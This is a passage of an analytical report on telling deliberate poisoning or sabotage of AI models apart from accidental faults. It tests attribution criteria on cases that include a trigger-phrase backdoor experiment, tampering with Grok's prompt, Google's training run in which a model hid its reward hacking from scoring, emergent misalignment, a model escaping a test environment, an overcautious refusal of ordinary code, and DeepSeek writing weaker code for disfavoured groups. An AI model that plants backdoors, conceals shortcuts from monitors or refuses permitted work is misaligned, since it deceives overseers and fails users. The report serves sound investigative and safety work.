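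An outsider may not be able to prove that the model they tested is the one that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing safeguard *model version attestation*, a verifiable, time-stamped record that links a behaviour to the exact model version, settings and retrieved documents behind it. Without this record, the regulator who learns that the provider has updated the model can describe the old behaviour from transcripts but cannot safely draw conclusions about it from new tests.

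### The cost of each mistake

How sure an investigator needs to be depends on what will happen next. If p is the probability that a supplier planted the fault, acting against the supplier makes sense when:

p > A / (A + M)

Here A is the harm from acting against an innocent supplier and M is the harm from failing to act against a guilty one. Setting a file aside while investigators check it does little harm. If a missed attack would do 20 times as much, setting the file aside is justified at any probability of poisoning above about 5%. A false public accusation does much more harm. If it would do nine times as much harm as a missed attack, the probability should be above 90% before anyone accuses the supplier. Under these assumptions, the flag that implied an 8% chance of poisoning would justify setting the file aside, but even the one that implied 69% would not justify an accusation.

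A missed attack mostly harms the developer and its users, while a false accusation mostly harms the supplier, who may be a freelancer with no way to contest it. A developer that sets the evidence threshold alone will therefore probably set it too low. A false accusation can also harm users, because a developer that believes it has found the culprit may stop looking for the faulty script, which will then produce the same error again.

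Accusations about disease can also damage relations between countries. *Assessing Readiness of International Investigations into Alleged Biological Weapons Use* (Brackmann, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2025) describes an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease in a Polish city that was a hub for aid to Ukraine, and an outbreak of Ebola in Uganda. People suspected a deliberate release in both cases, but local health agencies found that both outbreaks were natural.

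### A procedure that others can trust

The UN General Assembly established a mechanism for investigating such allegations in 1987, after reports of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq War. Any member state can ask the Secretary-General to investigate. If the Secretary-General agrees, a team chosen from experts nominated by member states should leave within 48 hours. The team interviews people and collects samples, and at least two laboratories receive identical sets. The laboratories report to the team, which reports to the Secretary-General, who informs every member state. Pilch and colleagues explain that investigators of a suspected attack must also maintain a chain of custody, documenting how they collect, transport and analyse each sample.

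A second laboratory can catch contamination or a mistake at the first, and the chain of custody makes it harder for someone to swap a sample unnoticed. Neither helps if the team collected the wrong samples, because two good laboratories will then agree on a misleading result.

The mechanism is a better guide to procedure than to results. It has never been used to investigate a biological attack. Its three investigations all concerned the alleged use of chemical weapons. One in Mozambique in 1992 was inconclusive, one in Azerbaijan the same year found no evidence of use, and one in Syria in 2013 found that chemical weapons had been used in four of seven instances. The mechanism's most realistic recent test was a 2022 exercise in Berlin, in which 19 experts from 16 countries investigated a fictional outbreak of drug-resistant plague among refugees. Brackmann and colleagues conclude that the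 mechanism is ready for use but that the experts needed more training in interviewing and sampling. This is not an outside assessment, because Brackmann and colleagues all helped to organise or evaluate the exercise.

Pilch and colleagues propose that investigators look for a natural source first and examine laboratories only if they don't find one. Investigators would ask for more intrusive access as the reasons for it grow, and keep looking for a natural source throughout. If there are signs of a deliberate release, law enforcement would join before the next round of sampling. For a model, investigators could likewise start with scripts, labelling guides and natural triggers, and ask for a supplier's private messages only if those don't explain the problem.

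There appears to be no equivalent of the UN mechanism for AI models. One would be easier to run in some ways, because investigators can give two teams identical copies of a dataset. But the owner would have to hand over confidential data and weights, and nobody keeps a list of experts and laboratories whose findings both the developer and the supplier would accept.

The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), part of the EU AI Act, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report a serious incident as soon as they establish a causal link with their system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that the limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The required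 link is between the system and the harm, so a provider can report an incident without knowing why the model misbehaved.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, delayed parts of the AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules that classify and govern high-risk systems will apply from December 2027 for uses such as employment and education, and from August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The postponed rules include the requirement to keep automatic logs, which would help grey-box investigators. The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025 but had not finalized it when the Forum reviewed the timetable in summer 2026.

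Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. The Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Developers should therefore find it easier to report a fault before they know its origin.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI informed the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

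The Omnibus also clarified the AI Office's powers to inspect companies remotely and on site, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). These inspections are probably the closest thing AI has to a UN team, but inspection by one authority is not the same as parallel analysis by independent laboratories.

Reporting rules will not supply a good base rate either. The EU's definition of a serious incident depends on harm that has already occurred, so it does not cover poisoned data that a developer finds before release. California requires developers of frontier models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident", and New York has adopted the same definition. One kind is unauthorised modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, but none mentions training data. Sidhu and colleagues find that AI has no widely adopted system for recording near misses. Attacks that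 developers catch early, which may have the best surviving evidence, could therefore be missing from the statistics.

### Wording the finding

A sentence such as "a contractor poisoned the chatbot" makes four claims at once. It identifies a cause (the data or training step that produced the behaviour), a source (where that data came from), an actor (who put it there) and an intent. If an investigator is 90% sure of each claim, given that the ones before it are true, the whole sentence has a probability of only 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Stating the four findings separately keeps the strong ones from lending support to the weak ones. For the bank's chatbot, they might read:

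| Question | Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Training on these 200 conversations produced the recommendations | Several versions trained without them rarely recommend the investment, while versions trained without 200 other conversations still do |
| Source | The conversations were already in the file that the broker delivered | The broker's archived copy contains them and matches the delivered file |
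| Actor | Undetermined | Four freelancers shared the account that uploaded them |
| Intent | Undetermined | The instructions are missing, and nobody has found drafts or messages |

The bank can remove the conversations based on these findings, and the broker can check what else came through the shared account. The findings do not justify accusing any of the four freelancers.

A question lower on the list may have a more certain answer than one above it. The anthrax letters were clearly deliberate long before investigators named a suspect. Similarly, a confession might establish intent before anyone has traced the data.

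Wang and colleagues offer precise terms for how well the evidence supports a suspected cause. They rebuild a reported incident in two versions that differ only in the suspected cause, and run AI agents on both. Five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the suspected cause and in at most 1% without it. They call a cause "supported" if the difference between versions is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, "suggestive" if harm occurs but the difference doesn't meet that standard, and "not reproduced" if harm never occurs.

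A "not reproduced" result should include the number of runs, because that limits how high the true rate could be. None of the three terms indicates whether anyone acted deliberately. For example, the shared database at Replit is a supported cause of an incident that had no attacker.

A finding of "undetermined" needs a stated reason, because otherwise some readers will take it to imply guilt and others innocence. The reason may be that the records never existed, that their owner refused to release them, or that investigators examined them and found conflicts. "No evidence of poisoning" is misleading if nobody had access to the training data. It would be better to write "Intent undetermined because the broker has not released its upload logs", so readers also know what could change the finding.

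## Testing the criteria on cases of known origin

The origin of some AI faults is reasonably well established, either because researchers caused them on purpose or because a developer later traced them. These cases are a rough test of whether the outbreak criteria would have pointed an investigator towards the right origin. Three were deliberate: an experiment in poisoning training data, alleged sabotage at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, and an unauthorised change to the chatbot Grok. The harm in the other cases was unplanned.

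The check is rough because anyone who applies the criteria to these cases already knows their origin, as did the people who scored past outbreaks. The cases are also not a random sample, since somebody had to notice each one, investigate it and make it public.

Five of the criteria bear most directly on intent:

- **Motive:** somebody who could have caused the behaviour had a known reason to want it.
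- **Odd link:** the behaviour connects things that ordinary training data would not be expected to connect.
- **Irregular route:** the cause got around the developer's normal procedure.
- **Narrow target:** the behaviour is concentrated on one group or one subject.
- **Purposeful output:** the output is specific and seems to serve somebody's aim.

A sign is "present" if the evidence shows it, "absent" if the evidence is against it, and "unknown" if public accounts are inconclusive. For laboratory experiments, the marks reflect what an investigator could find in the model and its training data without reading the paper. Place and time of onset are not marked because they help to find a source but are weak evidence of intent. Conclusive proof is not marked either, because it would only restate how the origin became known.

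### Gibberish after a strange phrase

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), which reported the largest experiment of its kind at the time. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

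With 250 documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size tested, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not work. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, by more than 50. The successful backdoors raised it by more than 200.

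An investigator who came across such a model would find that it behaves normally until a particular phrase makes it write nonsense. This odd link correctly suggests that someone planted it. Two other signs of poisoning are absent, which would wrongly suggest an accident. The target is not narrow, because the phrase has the same effect whatever the subject, and the output does not look purposeful, because few people have a use for nonsense. Motive and route are unknown, because the researchers put the documents into the training text themselves and did not imitate how a developer collects web pages.

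Because a few hundred poisoned documents were enough, despite being a tiny share of the text, an investigator should not dismiss a suspect source because it is small. But the same result makes small accidents more plausible as a cause. A damaged web page that a faulty script copied a few hundred times might also teach a model to respond strangely to a phrase, though Souly and colleagues did not test that.

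Models also write gibberish after strange phrases when nobody has planted anything. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Land and Bartolo (2024) explain in *Fishing for Magikarp* that this vocabulary is created separately from the model's training. A token can therefore be in the vocabulary but almost or entirely missing from the training text, so the model never learns what to do with it. People call these "glitch tokens", and the best-known is "SolidGoldMagikarp".

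According to *GlitchMiner* (2024), a glitch token can make a model repeat itself, write nonsense or answer a completely different question. Some can also get past content filters, which an attacker might want from a planted trigger. They aren't rare. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) analysed 7,895 of them from ten models. Researchers were still proposing repairs in *GlitchPatch* (October 2026).

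The odd link between phrase and output is as clear for "SolidGoldMagikarp" as for Souly and colleagues' trigger, and here it would mislead an investigator. Neither case has a narrow target or purposeful output. With only a transcript of each model writing nonsense after a strange phrase, an investigator would have no good reason to call one an attack and the other an accident.

The training text is much more helpful. A phrase planted through the data has to appear there with examples of the response, so searching for it would turn up the poisoned documents in the experiment. The same search would turn up almost nothing for a glitch token. An investigator who has the model but not the text can check whether the phrase is a single token in the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo combine that kind of check with test prompts and measurements of the weights, and *GlitchMiner* notes that the model's internal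 representation of a glitch token is often unusually small.

This comparison is not among the outbreak criteria. It works because researchers understand how glitch tokens arise and can predict what they will look like, much as the investigators in Kosovo knew to look for infected mice. It would not settle the case of the damaged web page, because that phrase would appear next to gibberish in the training text whether or not anyone had planned it.

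### A subject that keeps coming up

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up the false claim of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. The replies continued for a few hours.

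xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company said that this had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, and that it had reversed the change.

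Most of the criteria correctly indicate a deliberate change here. Baseball statistics have no ordinary connection with South African politics, the change bypassed a review, and the output kept to one subject and promoted one side of it. Only the motive is unknown. In its statement, xAI did not identify who made the change, and too many people have strong views on South African politics for the subject alone to identify anyone.

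But an investigator who concluded that somebody had poisoned Grok's training data would have been wrong. The criteria can suggest that somebody acted deliberately without showing which part of the system they changed. The timing was better evidence of that. A company can change or restore a prompt in minutes, whereas a fault in the weights would normally persist until the company replaced the model or blocked the output. Replaying the baseball question with the previous prompt would have confirmed that the prompt was the cause.

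The case also shows that a deliberate act can have accidental effects. Whoever changed the prompt presumably wanted Grok to give a particular answer about South Africa, but may not have wanted it to give that answer to people who asked about baseball. Those replies quickly exposed the change. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics and machine learning at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts. The harm may therefore have been wider than intended.

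All of this rests on xAI's own account. A company has reason to blame an unauthorised change rather than give an explanation that reflects badly on its management. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The prompts have since been public, so outsiders can check such explanations more easily.

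It isn't clear which outputs the explanation covers. That month, Grok also questioned the number of people killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder reported that xAI had not said whether these outputs were connected with the prompt change, while NPR, in July, treated them as part of the same incident. An investigator would need a case definition to settle which outputs to include before asking who was responsible.

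OpenAI's models also developed a habit of bringing up an irrelevant subject, in this case goblins. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company traced the habit to its source. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in their checks. They found that ChatGPT used "goblin" 175% more often than before the launch and "gremlin" 52% more often.

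The increase did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when the habit became more noticeable and OpenAI looked again. The habit was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. Epidemiologists compare people who ate a suspect dish with people who didn't in the same way.

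OpenAI then examined the rewards it had used to train the personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for being nerdy tended to score answers higher if they mentioned a goblin or gremlin than if they answered the same problem without one. The company had meant to encourage playful language and didn't know it was also rewarding mentions of creatures. As the habit grew in training with the Nerdy prompt, it grew by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. Some of the model's answers also went into later training data, which could reinforce the habit.

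The criteria do worse in this case. Two signs of a plan were present. The link between goblins and ordinary questions is odd, and the habit was concentrated in one group of users and one family of words. Both signs were useful for finding the source, but neither was evidence of intent. The reward was part of the normal training process, OpenAI found no one who had wanted the result, and mentioning goblins in metaphors does not serve anyone's aim.

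An outside investigator who looked only at GPT-5.5 would have had a harder time finding the cause of its goblin habit, since the product had no visible source for it. OpenAI never released that model with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, because its training had begun before the company found the cause. OpenAI could explain the habit because it had the training records of earlier models.

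OpenAI has good evidence, but it does not report training a second model on the same data with a corrected reward. Its conclusion rests on several comparisons that agree. That is probably enough to explain the goblins, but accusing a person of poisoning a model would require more evidence.

Models that call themselves Hitler may have acquired the habit in different ways. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. NPR reported that xAI then removed a directive, and Hall thought that changes to Grok had apparently encouraged it to reproduce toxic content. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, describes a laboratory experiment in which the training data was the cause. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that match Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. When a question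 asked for the same unusual answer format as those 90 examples, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. An investigator could not tell from the name alone whether to examine the training data or the prompt.

### Tampering and mistakes in the training process

In October 2024, after posts about the incident had spread on Chinese social media, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who it said had "maliciously interfered" with the training of AI models (Fortune, 2024). TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that ByteDance alleges the intern, a doctoral student, tampered with a research project's code in June and July out of dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources. The company dismissed the intern in August and later sued for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages and a public apology.

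A Beijing court agreed to hear the case, but no verdict appears to be public, so the deliberate origin is still only ByteDance's allegation. If the allegation is true, the intern sabotaged the training process by altering code rather than by poisoning data.

ByteDance's account includes a motive and a narrow target, since the interference affected one team's research and no official projects. But ByteDance described the motive after it had identified a suspect, and disputes over resources are common in research groups, so many people might have had the same grievance. The public reports give few details about how the training went wrong, so it is unknown whether there was an odd link or purposeful output. They also do not establish whether the changes bypassed a review.

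Training often fails for innocent reasons, such as a bug or a faulty machine, and engineers would naturally look for those first. According to ByteDance's dates, the tampering extended over parts of two months. The public learned of it only two months after the dismissal, once people had posted about it online. As with the Oregon salad bars, the case might never have been recorded if nobody had talked.

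Google's case from October 2026 is almost the reverse, because the behaviour looked like deliberate concealment but began with a mistake. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. They may also learn reward hacking, or getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

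The model kept taking shortcuts but mentioned them less often, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The run was small and not part of any product.

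A comparable run supports Google's explanation. In that run, the developers had hidden the reasoning from the scoring process, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant throughout training. The comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts, but it could not show whether someone had applied the penalty by mistake.

An investigator without that explanation would have found two suspicious signs. The output looked purposeful, because someone might have trained a model to cheat without admitting it in order to deceive its monitors. The route was also irregular. Google says it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, so a log of somebody breaking that rule could look incriminating. But the investigator would have found no odd link between a trigger and a response, no narrow target, and apparently nobody who wanted the result.

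If both companies' accounts are correct, the two cases differed mainly in intent. At each company, somebody changed how training worked and made the models worse. To tell a misdirected penalty from sabotage, an investigator would need to know who made the change, what they had been asked to do and how they reacted when the problem was discovered. The penalty also made the model's reasoning less reliable as evidence of why it misbehaved. After such training, reasoning that doesn't mention a shortcut is very weak evidence that the model didn't take one.

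### Hostility that nobody taught

Emergent misalignment is perhaps the best example of an innocent cause producing behaviour that looks malicious. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) finished language models on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a programming request with insecure code and does not warn the user. The models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, according to the summary in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026).

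They did this in 20% of answers to eight selected questions, and in 6% of answers to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The effect also varied between models, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it was strongest in GPT-4o and one version of Qwen2.5.

The researchers chose the insecure code deliberately, but it contained no praise of dictators. An investigator examining one of these models would see output that looks purposeful but has no obvious connection with insecure code, and would naturally suspect that somebody had trained the model on extremist writing. A search of the fine-tuning data would find no such writing, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that the data was not responsible.

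In a version of Qwen2.5 that had not yet been trained on bad examples, Nadaf found an internal pattern that distinguishes a reckless speaker from a cautious one. The pattern was similar across four unrelated subjects. Blocking it during training on bad advice reduced the share of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but blocking a random pattern of the same size made no difference. The model seems to have already had the potential for a hostile character, which the narrow training brought out.

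This evidence comes from one model of moderate size, and blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment did not cleanly separate the two. If the explanation is right, though, the details of the hostility are a poor guide to what the data's supplier wanted and may not even identify the kind of data. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), other researchers found that models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad data converge on a shared internal representation of general misalignment.

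Betley and colleagues also ran a control that is important for questions of intent. They kept the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. The broad hostility largely disappeared. Their explanation was that an assistant needs bad intentions to slip insecure code into somebody's program, but not to provide it for a lesson. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained on the teaching version still wrote insecure code about as often as those trained on the original requests.

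The control shows that a model's behaviour depends on the intentions its training text implies, which may differ from those of the people who supplied the text. Suppose a careless contractor collects vulnerable code from programming forums and pairs it with ordinary requests. The model would learn the same thing from that file if a saboteur had delivered it. Adding a single note about a security course could change the model's behaviour, even though the contractor's motives stayed the same.

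An investigator needs to read the requests as well as the answers, since the same 6,000 answers had very different effects when paired with different requests. A company that innocently removed the explanations from a teaching dataset to save space could produce a hostile model without adding any harmful examples.

Later work shows that the control did not completely remove the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching version and found almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they presented the same questions as preparation for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers either way. *Inoculation Prompting* reports a similar effect when a model was told "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity".

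These models behave well until they see an innocent phrase, then become hostile, as a model with a backdoor might. Nobody chose the phrase as a trigger; it worked because it resembled the setting in which the model had seen bad code. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, only 5% of the training examples were insecure code, yet asking the model to format its answer as a Python string was enough to bring out misaligned answers. They warn that bad examples could get into real training data by accident or through poisoning, and that related cues may then act as triggers. Hostility that depends on a trigger is therefore not proof that someone planted the trigger.

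The size of the effect depends on the model. GPT-4o trained on the teaching version gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the class prompt. Nadaf's tests on Qwen2.5 did not reproduce the original contrast. Models trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the teaching version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. Nadaf used a different judge to rate the answers, and the rates were low in both groups, so this result does not refute the original one. Still, an investigator cannot assume that a harmless explanation in the data will protect every model.

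In November 2025, Anthropic found a related effect without fine-tuning a model on insecure code. A model that learned reward hacking in the company's production training setup became misaligned more broadly. As Dubiński and colleagues describe the work, further training to make the model behave well left it misaligned in some contexts. When the model was told during training that reward hacking was acceptable, it cheated in the same way but no longer had to treat cheating as misconduct, and the broader misalignment fell substantially.

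This case would be harder for an investigator than the insecure code. In this kind of training the model learns from its own attempts and the scores they receive, so there is no file of bad examples to trace to a supplier. Although the behaviour looks purposeful and its link to the cause is odd, the cause was a scoring process that rewarded the wrong thing, so looking for a contributor with a grudge would waste time.

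### Faults that look ordinary

Other accidental faults look like accidents. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues reported that networks trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays had learned to identify which hospital an image came from. Pneumonia was much more common in one hospital's images than in another's, so the hospital helped predict the diagnosis. The networks often did worse on images from hospitals outside their training data. Reese and colleagues give a simpler example of the same problem, a model that always associates cows with grass.

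The criteria would have correctly classified the X-ray fault as an accident. The wrong diagnoses benefited no one in particular, the data came from hospitals in the normal way, and a link between hospital and diagnosis was to be expected because pneumonia rates differed. The only suspicious sign is that the errors were concentrated among patients from particular hospitals. But the square that Nwadike and colleagues planted in chest X-rays also led to wrong diagnoses linked to an irrelevant feature. Someone who saw only the diagnoses could have called both faults accidents, though the second was deliberate.

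Recent language models have a wide range of similar faults. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports examples from two Anthropic models. Asked whether 5+8=13, Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Sonnet 4.5 refused to write an ordinary piece of shopping code, apparently because the request contained words such as "voucher" and "invoice".

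Murray and colleagues think the cause is that developers assemble training data from separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour. If the collection that teaches a model to correct false claims uses a particular style of question, the model may learn to correct anyone who asks in that style. They used a search tool to look for such failures in seven models. When it searched Haiku 4.5 for unjustified corrections, 52% of the 75 outputs it finally selected were clear examples. Because the tool deliberately concentrates on prompts that cause failures, this percentage does not measure how often ordinary users would see the problem.

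The researchers could trace failures to patterns in the training data only for Tülu 3, whose developers have published all of that data. The causes were often simple, such as a correlation nobody had noticed or a broad idea represented by a few narrow examples. It is reasonable to infer that the failures in Haiku 4.5 and the other closed models were also accidental, but this has not been established. An outsider who found that a model denied true statements about one company could not assume that the cause was an accident.

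### The pattern of errors

The marks for the main cases are as follows. Those for ByteDance and Grok depend on the companies' own accounts.

| Case | Motive | Odd link | Irregular route | Narrow target | Purposeful output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deliberate** | | | | | |
| Pretraining experiment | Unknown | Present | Unknown | Absent | Absent |
| ByteDance | Present | Unknown | Unknown | Present | Unknown |
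| Grok, May 2025 | Unknown | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| **Not deliberate** | | | | | |
| Chest X-rays | Unknown | Absent | Absent | Present | Absent |
| Glitch tokens | Unknown | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Emergent misalignment | Unknown | Present | Unknown | Absent | Present |
| Google's misapplied penalty | Absent | Absent | Present | Absent | Present |
| OpenAI's goblins | Absent | Present | Absent | Present | Absent |

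Some of the marks are debatable. The goblin case is marked as having a narrow target because the goblins were concentrated among users of one personality, but those users had chosen it and most of them suffered no harm. Someone who thought a narrow target required harm to a group would mark the sign absent. Adding up the marks would hide these judgments and treat unknowns as evidence of innocence.

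Output that seems purposeful is the most misleading sign of deliberate poisoning. It appeared in emergent misalignment and in Google's training run, where nobody wanted the behaviour, but not in the pretraining experiment, where researchers planted it. An investigator who relied on this sign would suspect whoever supplied the insecure code of spreading extremism, and would probably treat the planted gibberish as a technical fault. People tend to see a plan behind hostile or secretive behaviour, but language models can behave in these ways without anyone planning it.

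An odd link is more useful for showing that something needs explaining than for identifying the cause. It would have drawn attention to Grok and the pretraining experiment, but also to glitch tokens and goblins. A narrow target was most useful for deciding where to look, as when OpenAI traced the goblins to the Nerdy personality.

An irregular route is probably the most useful of the five criteria, but it was present both at xAI and in Google's mistake, so an investigator has to look at how somebody departed from the procedure. Getting around a review usually takes effort and knowledge that the review exists, while applying a penalty to the wrong part of a model's output can be a simple slip. The investigator would still need the records to tell which had happened. Motive is less useful because it is unknown in five of the eight cases.

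The origins of these cases are known because researchers reported what they had done, companies examined their records, or developers compared training runs. The pattern of behaviour alone did not establish the origin in any of them. Glitch tokens come closest to being an exception, because their cause leaves a recognisable mark in the vocabulary and the weights.

The deliberate cases are also less varied than they seem. Only the pretraining experiment involved poisoned data, and its models were made for research. None of the three is a confirmed attack on the training data of a model in public use, so they give little indication of whether the criteria would do better or worse on such an attack.

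Sabotage that resembles an ordinary fault is particularly likely to be missing from the cases of known origin, because engineers may restart a failed training run or delete a corrupted file without asking what caused the problem. ByteDance says it found its saboteur, but nobody knows how many similar cases other companies have fixed without investigating.

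## Testing the criteria on disputed cases

In two well-known disputes, some people suspect China of arranging for an AI model to write insecure code for its opponents, and Russia of trying to make Western chatbots repeat its propaganda. We can use these cases to see what happens when investigators apply the criteria to a suspect they already distrust, but not to check whether the criteria give the right answer, because neither dispute is settled.

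### Code for a client in Tibet

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released the language model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and let anyone download its weights. The American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike describes an experiment on R1 in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks and a system prompt describing it as a helpful assistant that generates code. Some versions of the prompt also named a client, such as a financial institution, and a political detail, such as "based in Tibet" or "run by the Falun Gong", a religious movement that China has banned. The researchers ran every task five times with each of the 121 versions, for 30,250 runs. They used the downloaded model, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the results.

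A second language model graded the code. Without added details, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the client was an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though it is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. Mentions of the Falun Gong and of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China, also made the code significantly less secure, though none of the added details was relevant to the tasks.

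The evidence for a real effect is fairly good but not overwhelming. CrowdStrike ran each version of the prompt 250 times. If the runs were independent, a difference as large as the one for Tibet would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But CrowdStrike compared 120 versions with the baseline, so three or four differences of that size would be expected by chance alone, and it does not say how it allowed for this. It is more convincing that several politically sensitive names had the same effect, but CrowdStrike gives the rate for only one of them.

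The grading is another weak point. A person checked 85 answers, fewer than one per version of the prompt, and found that the grading model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. The check was too small to show whether the grading model graded code that mentioned Tibet more harshly.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 for a complete website for Uyghurs. R1 produced a working site, but anyone could open the administrators' page without logging in. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A website for a football fan club had much less serious flaws.

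### A plan or a side effect

It is reasonable to suspect that R1's insecure code was planned. China's government treats Tibetan, Uyghur and Falun Gong activists as threats, and DeepSeek must obey Chinese law. Insecure software would make it easier to spy on these groups. In one example, R1 produced payment code that exposed secret values, with an assurance that the code followed "PayPal's best practices". The case shows four of the five signs used for the cases of known origin: a motive, an odd link, a narrow target and output that could serve somebody's aim. If DeepSeek did train R1 to do this, the behaviour would be a backdoor but not data poisoning, because the developer intended it.

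Chinese regulation could also have led to the same behaviour without anyone planning it. AI services in China must "adhere to core socialist values" and not produce content that undermines national unity. A developer that followed these rules would train its model to respond cautiously on these subjects. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 specifically to write insecure code. It suggests that R1 learned to associate the names with something bad and that this association affected the code it wrote, a form of emergent misalignment. In that case, DeepSeek would have planned the censorship but not the flaws in the code, and may not have known about them.

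The evidence of the censorship is direct. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for the Falun Gong, while Western models almost always accepted them. R1 sometimes noted in its written reasoning that the group was sensitive, planned the code in detail anyway, and then refused in its final answer. The researchers had no filter running, so the refusals must have come from the weights.

The refusals also count against sabotage, since someone who wanted the Falun Gong to use insecure software would want the model to supply it. The payment code was not valid PHP, the programming language the user had requested, so it would not run and would be of little use to a spy. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), a summary of the first public reports, lists the Islamic State among the affected groups. Almost every government opposes the Islamic State, so the pattern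 may reflect a general disapproval of certain groups rather than a list of Beijing's enemies. None of this rules out sabotage, because saboteurs can be clumsy and different people may have trained the refusals and planted the flaws.

Evidence of a motive hardly changes the odds that the flaws were deliberate. The government's hostility to these groups would explain sabotage, but it also explains the censorship that may have caused the flaws by accident.

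### Later tests and the House report

The closest later test is *What's in America's Code?* (2026) by Booz Allen, an American technology company that works for the US government. In May 2026, the company tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, using CrowdStrike's wording for the basic prompt. It compared the security of each model's code with and without a statement that the code was for a US federal agency. With the statement, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%. The scores of MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro rose by 20% or less, Kimi K2.5's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%.

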